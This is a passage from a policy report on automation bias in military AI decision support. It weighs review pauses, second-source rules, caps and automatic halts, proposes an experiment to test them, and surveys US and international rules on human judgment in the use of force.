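| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people who could use the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who had to wait for it. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored about a point higher, but the differences between individual groups were not statistically significant. The gains in the last column are firmer evidence that extra time helped people who began alone much more than those who began with the chatbot. A longer review may therefore achieve little if the machine's answer is on the screen throughout.

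Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, while making about as many arguments. That benefit could help officers who already expect an attack. However, the experiment did not test whether people would resist wrong advice, because the chatbot generally described the documents accurately.

### Making people use the time

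Software can enforce a minimum review time by keeping the "approve" button inactive until the time is up. The minimum should be longer for acts that could do more harm or are harder to undo. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI warning. Will others see the response? Can leaders reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow their options before they understand what is happening? A headquarters might set no minimum for an internal alert, ten minutes for a visible movement of forces and an hour for a strike that could start a war. These times are only illustrations.

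Making people wait does not by itself make them think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people worked with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each answer. The delay did not change how they used it, but those who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Participants often took a delay to mean that the AI was deliberating, though some found the long waits frustrating or began to doubt the system. A pause before a recommendation appears could therefore make it more convincing without leading anyone to check it, while a pause afterwards at least gives people something to examine during the wait.

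Designers have tried to fill the time with tasks that force people to reflect. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people, three such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may not be the ones who most need help.

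Newer results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts, some of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. People who identified assumptions missed the fewest errors and did not report a heavier mental workload. They missed significantly fewer errors than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than the group that did neither task. Users found the "what if" questions more helpful, and combining the two tasks brought no further improvement.

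Other attempts have failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who predicted whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias introduced by AI recommendations. An earlier randomised trial, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, found no benefit for doctors, but could not establish whether the tool was useless or the doctors had barely engaged with it.

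Forced reflection can also make people too sceptical. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), people who checked facts through a series of intermediate steps became more critical of the AI, but they also lost confidence and relied less on its final advice. This could lead them to reject correct advice. An officer who reacted the same way might dismiss a real attack.

The effort that checking takes may partly explain the mixed results. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer was easier than working it out from scratch. If this applies to warnings, ten minutes and a telephone line to a radar station would help much more than ten minutes with only the software's display.

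People also may not follow the procedure. Talbert expects officers under pressure to find workarounds and warns that compliance may become a ritual. An officer could write the same sentence for every target, or open six files at once so that all six timers run at the same time.

### A second source and a second person

Under a second-source rule, each escalation needs evidence that could not share the first source's error. In the example of the ship, the software's report might justify closer surveillance, but boarding would require confirmation from a port inspection or an informant. If the boarding went badly and officers then reported an approaching attack, that report would need its own confirmation. Someone also has to trace each report to its origin, because two intelligence reports that appear to agree may both rely on the same satellite image or language model.

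A second AI system might help people decide which advice to check more closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate and serious errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on the average of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone, though the true gain could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. By comparison, an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found that flawed advice lowered doctors' scores by 14 points.

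The traffic light would suit a busy headquarters because it directed attention to doubtful cases instead of delaying everyone equally. But the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Warning systems trained on the same simulated attacks could all show green for the same mistake.

A military can also add people to a decision. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets, on tasks including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. In all ten datasets, the arrangement was more accurate than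 giving one person the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

The gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tie-breaker sided against the AI only 47 percent of the time, whereas people who received the wrong advice directly kept their own answer 80 percent of the time. Compared with ordinary advice, the arrangement raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 when the AI was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, the arrangement would help only if the AI was right more than about 53 percent of the time. The AI in these datasets was right 77 percent of the time, but the accuracy of the Air Force's target-recognition software fell to about 25 percent in unfamiliar conditions.

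A rule can instead treat disagreement between reviewers as a reason not to escalate. Suppose each of two reviewers independently catches half of all false alarms and wrongly rejects 10 percent of real warnings. If both must approve an escalation, they stop 75 percent of false alarms but also block 19 percent of real warnings. That tradeoff suits a retaliatory strike that can be delayed, but not a decision to shoot down an incoming missile.

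Extra reviewers can't fully make up for a machine that raises too many false alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had read first. They were better at correcting the AI's mistakes than their colleagues'. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent, because the AI flagged more healthy women at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

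### Caps and automatic halts

A cap limits recommendations to the number that people can review properly. Five reviewers who need ten minutes for each case can handle 30 an hour, so a cap of 24 an hour would leave them some of the slack that kept the line short in the queueing example. A cap can ease what Amoroso and colleagues call an induced shortage of time, but not an inherent one, such as that imposed by a missile's flight time. It will work only if commanders stop rewarding staff for the number of targets they approve.

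Someone also has to decide which recommendations fall outside the cap. If the software ranks them and discards the lowest, it determines what people see, which is the problem Talbert describes. Reviewers could reserve four of the 24 places for a random sample of low-ranked cases, which would give them some chance of noticing if the ranking was wrong.

An automatic halt is modeled on the five-second trading pause during the stock market crash of May 2010. Software would count how many times the two sides' automatic systems respond to each other. If the count exceeded, for example, six in a minute, the systems on the software's own side would stop escalating until a person had reviewed the responses and restarted them. Officers could use the pause to contact the other side.

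A military can halt only its own systems, but that may still be enough to stop the escalation. An opponent that learned what triggers the halt could set it off with a burst of harmless moves before a real attack, so missile interception should keep running during a halt. A system left in automatic mode may also fire as soon as someone restarts it, as a Patriot battery did in April 2003, so systems should restart in a mode in which a person approves each step.

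### When does a pause pay?

A pause has a cost if the attack is real and a benefit if the alarm is false. It pays if

*(1 − p) × r × F > p × D*

where *p* is the chance that the warning is true, *r* is the share of false alarms that the pause catches, *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *D* is the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Rearranging gives the smallest ratio of *F* to *D* at which a pause is worthwhile:

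*F ÷ D > p ÷ [(1 − p) × r]*

| Chance that the warning is true | Pause catches 10% of false alarms | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 91% | 101 | 25 | 13 |
| 99% | 990 | 248 | 124 |

If a pause catches 40 percent of false alarms and the warning is as likely to be true as false, pausing is worthwhile only if acting on a false alarm would do more than 2.5 times as much harm as waiting through a real attack. If the warning is 91 percent likely to be true, acting on a false alarm would have to do about 25 times as much harm.

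Nobody has measured *r* for a military warning, but 40 percent is plausible for a well-designed pause. In the alien-puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had no timer and answered before seeing the advice followed wrong advice about 40 percent less often than people who had a timer and saw the advice from the start. Extra time alone may achieve much less. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, it did not reduce how often people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers. If *r* is zero, no pause is worth the delay.

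The best length for a pause depends on when new evidence will arrive. In the earlier crisis example, where a satellite alarm is right 91 percent of the time, waiting for an independent radar would catch nearly every false alarm and so lower the required ratio from 25 to about 10. A pause that ended a minute before the radar result arrived would have most of the drawbacks of waiting and very little benefit.

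A secure second-strike capability lowers *D*, because a government that can retaliate later loses less by waiting. If *F* is 20 times *D*, a pause that catches 40 percent of false alarms is not worthwhile at 91 percent. If secure submarines halve *D*, *F* becomes 40 times *D* and the same pause is worthwhile.

The formula leaves out the danger that a pause will lead people to reject a real warning. If they reject a share *w* of real warnings because of the pause, and each such mistake does harm *M*, the right-hand side becomes *p* × (*D* + *w* × *M*). Suppose *w* is 5 percent and *M* is ten times *D*. At even odds, the required ratio of *F* to *D* rises from 2.5 to 3.75.

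Leaders are also likely to misjudge *p* when they are most afraid. If they estimate it at 91 percent when the true figure is 9 percent, they will demand a ratio of 25 before agreeing to wait, although 0.25 would be enough. This is a good reason to set the rules for pauses in peacetime rather than leave the choice to people who already expect an attack.

### Acts that must be fast and steps that can wait

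If an enemy knows that a headquarters always waits ten minutes before striking, it can fire a missile and move its launcher in nine. This is a serious objection to deliberate pauses, and it means a higher *D* in the formula. A military can reduce the problem by keeping the length of its pauses secret and by using the wait to shelter crews and ready its interceptors, but some mobile targets will still escape.

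Enemies can also exploit haste. Talbert describes reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which one side wasted its strikes on decoys and lost about half its forces while the real threats moved freely. Checking a second source or waiting a few more minutes might have exposed some of the decoys.

Missile defence often allows no delay, and Talbert would relax the safeguards for it and for defence against drone swarms. RSIS also acknowledges that delay may be too risky in some crises. But some defensive acts are less urgent than others. Defenders have seconds to destroy an incoming missile, but they usually have longer to bomb the site that launched it. The other side may also take a defensive act, such as moving aircraft out of danger, for preparation to attack, as China did with the American missile defences in the film's backstory.

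| Act | Time pressure | Suitable pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Wake officers, recheck sensors | High, but a mistake costs little | None |
| Intercept an incoming missile | Seconds | None at the moment of firing |
| Disperse aircraft or raise alert levels | Minutes to hours | A short review and a message to the other side |
| Strike the launch site | Depends on whether the enemy can fire again or move | Judgment before advice, a second source and a separate approver |
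| Use nuclear weapons | Low if the forces can survive an attack | All of these, with a wait for as long as the forces stay secure |

Fast defensive action can still kill the wrong people, but much of the checking can happen beforehand. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, while commanders had much longer to examine the classification rules and the missing communications equipment.

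## How could research test these safeguards?

No published experiment appears to have tested a pacing rule on military teams in a crisis. A direct test would have to vary the time available, the direction of the machine's errors and the pacing rule separately, because in a real headquarters they tend to change together. As a crisis worsens, deadlines shorten, commanders lower alarm thresholds and staff skip checks, so nobody can tell afterwards which change caused the harm.

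### One experiment in detail

Suppose each team consists of five serving officers: a commander, an intelligence officer, an operations officer, a legal adviser and someone who runs the software. Jacquelyn Schneider told The Record that she generally puts wargame players in groups of four to six, which are small enough for a rich discussion. Over a day, the team works through an invented crisis with 20 incidents, such as a missile unit leaving its base. Ten are preparations for a real attack and ten are harmless, but the team doesn't know the proportion. The software labels each incident hostile or harmless, and the team either holds or escalates by raising the alert level, moving forces or firing.

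Researchers randomly give each team one setting from each row:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Time for each incident | 4 minutes, or 20 minutes |
| Direction of machine bias | Overrates threats, underrates them, or errs equally both ways |
| Pacing rule | None; a two-minute lock on the "approve" button; or two minutes in which the team records its own verdict and reads a second source before seeing the software's verdict |

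Every version of the software is wrong about six incidents. The first calls six harmless events hostile, the second calls six attacks harmless, and the third makes three errors of each kind. Keeping the number of errors equal lets researchers separate the effect of bias from the effect of accuracy.

The lock makes teams wait without giving them new information, so comparing it with the second-source rule shows how much of any benefit comes from delay and how much from evidence and independent judgment. Each team keeps one time limit all day because people in an earlier experiment kept hurrying after the timer was removed. A few extra teams work without software to show how often officers judge these incidents correctly on their own.

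### What to count

An unwarranted step up is any increase in alert, movement or fire in response to a harmless incident. A real attack counts as missed if the team is still holding when the deadline passes. Researchers report each error as a share of the ten incidents in which it could happen. They also record decision time, from the first sensor report to the order.

Researchers can measure whether a team's trust matches the software's accuracy by subtracting the share of wrong advice the team follows from the share of right advice it follows. A team that follows 90 percent of right advice and 60 percent of wrong advice scores 30 points, while one that follows 70 percent of right advice and 20 percent of wrong advice scores 50. A team that always follows the software's advice or always overrules it scores zero.

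Researchers have to count both unwarranted actions and failures to act when action was warranted, because a team that never acted would have a perfect record on the first. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues scored both. They showed short films to 81 Australian trainee officers, who decided whether to shoot a person approaching their colleagues. In one series of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. If the study's statistical model is an ordinary logit, its coefficients imply that in the clearer footage trainees were right about 93 percent of the time with the rifle and 29 percent with the camera. A single accuracy figure would have hidden that most mistakes were wrongful shootings.

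The value of pacing also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose pacing cuts unwarranted steps from 40 to 20 percent of harmless incidents but raises the share of attacks missed from 10 to 20 percent, and officers consider a missed attack three times as bad as an unwarranted step. If 50 of 100 incidents are attacks, pacing prevents ten unwarranted steps but adds five missed attacks, which count as 15, so it does more harm than good. If only five of the 100 are attacks, it prevents 19 unwarranted steps and adds an average of 0.5 missed attacks, which count as 1.5. Researchers should therefore publish the two rates separately, so that each military can apply its own weights.

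Two results would count against pacing. Paced teams might take about as many unwarranted steps as other teams, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a worthwhile reduction. Or pacing might prevent unwarranted steps but cause missed attacks that outweigh that benefit. If this happened only with the four-minute limit, it would count against pacing in fast crises but not in slower ones. Researchers should publish the smallest worthwhile reduction and the weights given to missed attacks and unwarranted steps before the experiment, because supporters of pacing could otherwise adjust them afterward to make a disappointing result look better.

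### How many teams it would take

The best available starting point is the rate at which people follow wrong advice, which Kahn and colleagues put at 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for West Point cadets. Suppose a pacing rule halves it. The number of decisions needed in each group is

*n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* is the rate without the rule, *p₂* the rate with it, and *p̄* their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, which means that if the rule did nothing, chance alone would produce a "significant" difference in one experiment in 20. The 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power. If the rule really does halve the rate, four experiments in five will detect it and one will miss it.

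The formula gives about 222 decisions per group to detect a fall in the error rate from 18.2 to 9.1 percent, and about 531 to detect a fall from 8.3 to 4.15 percent. The second number is larger because careful people make fewer mistakes for the rule to prevent. In both cases, researchers would expect a little over 40 errors in the group without the rule and half as many in the group with it.

Only decisions with wrong advice count towards these totals, and they must be independent. Repeated decisions by one person are not, because someone who trusts software on Monday will probably trust it on Tuesday. Ten answers from a person who always says yes reveal little more than the first one did. The standard correction multiplies the number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions each person or team makes and *ρ* measures how alike those decisions are, from 0 (independent)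 to 1 (identical). With an illustrative *ρ* of 0.2, these are the numbers of teams required:

| Wrong-advice decisions per team | Teams per group, starting from 18.2% | Teams per group, starting from 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 531 |
| 6 | 74 | 177 |
| 12 | 60 | 142 |
| Unlimited | 45 | 107 |

Doubling the length of the day, so that each team faces twelve wrong-advice decisions instead of six, would reduce the number of teams needed by only 14 per group at the higher starting rate. Recruiting more teams is usually a better use of money than keeping each team longer.

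Testing all three pacing rules with six such decisions per team would take 222 teams, or 1,110 officers, at the civilian rate, and 531 teams, or 2,655 officers, at the cadets' rate. By comparison, a later version of *Human vs. Machine* had 214 experts in 48 teams. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) had 580 players in 115 teams, a large number for a wargame.

These totals are minimums. Across the three versions of the software, only half of the wrong verdicts are false alarms, so a separate test of unwarranted steps would need more teams. Testing whether pacing works better with 20 minutes than with four would take about four times as many teams as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The starting rates also come from people working alone to judge aircraft, and teams may do better or worse. A sensible programme would first screen several rules on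 individuals, then test the most promising one on teams against no rule. That second stage would take 148 teams at the civilian rate.

Small experiments are especially hard to interpret when they find no effect. Dobos and colleagues found that labels imitating AI software did not significantly change the trainees' decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. But in the clearer rifle-and-camera clips, the margin of error was wide enough that correct labels could have raised the odds of a right decision by half or cut them by a third. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong. The result gives good reason to doubt that soldiers always defer to software, but it is weak evidence that such labels have no effect.

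### What tests of individuals leave out

Researchers can test large samples of soldiers when each person works alone. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Features that explained the software's advice reduced the aversion.

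This does not necessarily conflict with the 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets, because those reviewers were under pressure to produce targets, which an experiment on individuals does not normally recreate. Kahn and colleagues suggest using team experiments to study procedures that tell staff to trust software too much. Researchers could instruct half of the teams to accept the software's assessment unless they can disprove it. They could also give contradictory evidence to the most junior player and record whether it reaches the commander, or have a second team take over halfway through with only a log and a short briefing.

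Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* reports on an Australian National University project on the use of AI in decisions to go to war. In one of the project's policy briefs, Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis warn that a state can build automation bias into its procedures by cutting the time set aside for checks. They also expect AI to route information around existing chains of command. Another contributor, Neil Renic, proposes virtual-reality exercises that vary the speed of events to find the point at which people can no longer question or override the system. The experiment above uses only two time limits, so it could miss that point. A follow-up might use limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes.

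These briefs are recommendations from researchers, and the project did not test them on military staffs. They do point out that somebody in a headquarters has to install a pacing rule and keep it switched on, a problem that would not show up in a laboratory because researchers can enforce the rule there.

Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, call the people who do this work integrators. They include project managers, engineers, lawyers and human-factors specialists, who fit software into an organisation and connect the software's developers with its users. They need to understand both groups but may have less power than the users, who can include ministers and generals. An integrator on a temporary contract may keep quiet about a fault. A senior user who finds a safeguard irritating may have it removed or switch to publicly available software.

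Müller and colleagues give an example from 2025, when senior American officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen in a group chat on the Signal messaging app. A journalist was in the group because one official's phone had saved the journalist's number under someone else's name. The encryption worked, so a test of the app alone would have found nothing wrong.

Companies often check such arrangements with A/B tests, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Müller and colleagues point out that these tests hardly work with a handful of powerful users who change with each government. They base their account of integrators on reasoning and professional experience, and do not measure how often integrators give way. An experiment could add an integrator to each team, let the commander ask for the pacing rule to be switched off, and count how often the integrator agrees.

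An adversary can also learn to exploit a pacing rule. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to the Australian project, describes a hypothetical case in which slow oversight of AI delays a state's decisions and so weakens deterrence. To test this, researchers could tell an opposing team about the rule and reward it for successful attacks. If the defenders missed more attacks as the day went on, the day's average would understate the danger. Live opponents make every game different, which adds noise, so this test should come after a rule has worked against scripted incidents.

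### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Whether one change in the advice or display alters individual judgments | Leaves out staff, rank and real consequences |
| Laboratory team | Whether a rule changes error rates when researchers know the right answers | Needs many teams and simplified tasks |
| Wargame | What groups choose in a rare crisis, and their reasons | Often has no agreed right answer; experts are scarce |
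| Military exercise | Whether staff follow a rule with their own equipment, ranks and shifts | Rarely has a comparison group; staff know it is an exercise |
| Incident records | Which failures happen in service | Cannot show what would have happened under another rule |

Wargames can reveal mechanisms that researchers did not expect. Schneider and colleagues varied whether teams could hack an opponent's nuclear command system and whether their own was vulnerable. Much of the earlier literature predicted that vulnerability would frighten leaders into using nuclear weapons early. In the games, the riskiest behaviour came from teams that were overconfident about their ability to hack the enemy. Some vulnerable teams also gave launch authority to lower commanders or to automatic systems, a danger that researchers would have missed if they had counted only early nuclear strikes.

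Wargames can also be run as randomised trials. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. How much AI a rival state used had no observable effect on the players' strategy. But the games varied what players knew about the rival's AI, so they do not show how players would treat advice from their own AI.

Incident records are the only one of these methods that covers real operations. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that officers in each unit document software flaws and user mistakes, as the American services already do for other mishaps. The records would be far more useful if they also covered routine use, because ten wrong approvals in 50 cases is a much higher error rate than ten in 50,000. They would still not show whether advice to start a war was right. Müller and colleagues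 argue that nobody can check this afterwards, since the alternative never happened. Such advice therefore has to be tested in simulations, where researchers decide in advance what the enemy is doing.

### Secret systems and ageing results

Outside researchers can rarely test the software that militaries use. A replica like the one in *Black Box Warfare* solves part of this problem by reproducing what the user sees, but researchers cannot use it to measure how often the real system is wrong, or in which direction. To measure this, outsiders could write a test for staff with security clearance to run. The staff could then publish the error rates while keeping the incidents and the exact length of any pause secret. A military might still publish only flattering results, but if each test were publicly registered beforehand, outsiders could at least see when a result was missing.

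Results also go out of date. A benchmark of one model's nuclear choices may be a poor guide to its successor's, and Müller and colleagues warn that updating a model can disrupt everything an integrator has built around it. This is less of a problem for the proposed experiment because its software follows a script, so it measures how officers respond to a particular pattern of errors, whichever model produces them. After each update, testers could run the new model on a fixed set of incidents, some of them unpublished to keep them out of its training data. They would need to repeat the experiment with people only if the model's errors fell outside the range already tested or the display had changed.

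Officers also change as they get used to AI in everyday life. Every year or two, a military could repeat the test without a pacing rule to see whether its officers had become more willing to accept wrong advice.

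## Do existing rules protect time for human judgment?

A pause that works in an experiment will help in a crisis only if hurried staff cannot switch it off, and preventing that normally takes a rule. The main rules on military AI often require a person to take part in a decision, and some call for checks on bias, but none sets a minimum time for that person to think.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

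In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The agreement is not binding, and Shanahan regards it as a first step. It covers the order to fire but not the warnings and advice that come before it, so a president could order a launch seconds after a false alarm from AI software without breaking the agreement.

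In a 2022 working paper, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and assessment. But the paper doesn't mention AI, and human control over an assessment could mean anything from checking the radar data to clicking "approve".

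The US State Department used similar wording in a draft of its Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary commitments from 2023. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons, but it addresses bias more directly than the nuclear promises do. It calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI to reduce automation bias, and separately to minimise unintended bias in the systems. Treating the two problems separately is sensible, but training does little to help officers who have no time to apply it.

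### The UN talks

Governments have spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 they were still working on a draft text. It combined prohibitions with regulations and emphasised the role of people in the use of force, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a binding treaty, called this structure a valuable framework. The expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. Even if governments agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could leave out software that only recommends targets.

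The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the wider subject of AI in the military domain in December 2024, and governments met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges on it rather than negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for those meetings, covers the use of AI, including as decision support, to decide whom to attack, with what force, and with how much expected harm to civilians.

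### A rule for weapons that leaves out advice

The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that this does not mean a person must control each attack. A commander could study an area and decide to send in a weapon that then chooses its own targets. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review if the military need is urgent. Under this rule, the commander may exercise judgment hours before the attack. That leaves plenty of time to think, but the situation may have changed by the time the weapon fires.

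Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. For example, it did not apply to the language model behind the false report about the Chinese ship, because the model was not a weapon. They blame this gap on the assumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person still makes the decision. They argue that the software has already narrowed the choices by then.

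Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support. One named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI had proposed the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and the military would keep readable records of the software's reasoning. These requirements are useful, but they set no minimum time for a careful review. A headquarters that wanted 1,000 decisions an hour from 20 people could claim that 72 seconds per decision was careful enough.

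The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive by July 2026. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January memo on AI strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. But in July, Basumallik and colleagues still treated the requirement as in force, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) still called for an update. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the briefing need not be public. An expert quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) wants Congress to legislate because the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive without lawmakers' approval.

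### Assessing the model

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to assess its AI models. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a special team to write a common assessment framework. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The team has until June 2027 to finish it, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems.

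This duty can cover decision-support software because it is not limited to weapons. But Congress set no minimum standard of performance, and a system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users. A warning program used in a few command posts could easily fall below the threshold.

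The team could require testers to report false alarms and missed attacks separately, which would reveal machine bias, but the section does not oblige it to. An assessment of the model alone would also miss faults in the surrounding procedures, such as a deadline that leaves officers too little time to check a warning.

At a hearing in Congress on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was apparently a hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members. Its witnesses included staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which want tighter rules, so the experiments on automation bias are better evidence for the same point.

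### The bills for 2027

Both chambers of Congress wrote new rules into their drafts of the next defence authorisation act. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version would require the military to design and use these systems so that people can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise and stop them, and the Pentagon would record failures and near misses. Liang also reports a proposed two-thirds budget cut for the office responsible for testing.

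Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the two drafts. The Senate draft covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and provides for training staff to question and override the software. The House draft would update Directive 3000.09 to include systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. This update would close much of the gap Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, but perhaps not in the case of the Chinese ship, because a general-purpose language model that an analyst uses for a report may not be "intended" to influence a boarding.

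Neither draft deals with the pace of operations. According to Just Security, the Senate's bills don't specify how much time, information and independence operators need for their involvement to be a real safeguard. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the act on 8 December. Negotiators can change or drop provisions from the earlier drafts, and the new rules will bind the Pentagon only if the act becomes law.

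| Rule | Does it require a person? | Does it protect time? | Does it check bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi agreement, 2024 (voluntary) | Yes, for nuclear launches | No | No |
| US, British and French statement, 2022 (voluntary) | Yes, including for information behind nuclear decisions | No | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 (voluntary) | In general terms | No | Yes, in both machines and users |
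| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgment, for weapons only | No | Indirectly, through testing |
| Section 1533 | No | No | Only if the framework includes it |
| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Yes, for weapons and AI used in targeting | No | Indirectly, through testing and training |
| House draft for 2027 | Yes, including for decision support | No | Indirectly, through testing and training |

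### Five seconds by law

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks with lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The group argues that people need at least about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation, and gain little from having more than about seven. This argument relies partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars.

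Understanding a traffic scene is much easier than establishing whether a building is still a military base. Under the proposed five-second minimum, one officer could lawfully approve 720 attacks an hour. The reviewer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets took four times as long as that minimum. The group also cites the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet, saying the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute and still made the mistake.

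The group says five seconds is necessary for judgment but does not guarantee it. The proposal would at least make human approval the default for weapons that can now attack without that approval. It would do almost nothing for decision support, where people already have more time and the difficulty is getting them to use it.

A bipartisan House bill is closer to what the evidence supports. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That could make staff take time to check a target without setting a fixed number of seconds. But sources that don't use AI can also be wrong. If reports about the school in Minab are accurate, outdated records would have confirmed it as a target.

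The military objection to all such rules is that slower forces lose. The Pentagon's January memo says that "speed wins", and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that AI had shortened the time needed to coordinate targeting during the war with Iran. Stanley (2026) presented this as a way of strengthening human judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that the objection is strongest when an enemy jams communications, because a weapon that must wait for approval then stops working. The group adds that jamming also prevents anyone from calling off a mistaken attack.

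The need for speed justifies exempting missile interception, and perhaps some weapons that have lost contact with their operators. It doesn't justify rushing the review of a fixed building as a target, since the building can't move. A law could therefore require commanders to set a review time for each kind of act and report it to Congress in secret.

### Limits on AI in nuclear command

The Senate committee's draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also ban it from nuclear targeting, Liang reports. A ban limited to launch decisions would still allow AI in early warning and intelligence. Banning it there too would remove more of the danger, but would also rule out software that might catch faulty sensors and prevent false alarms.

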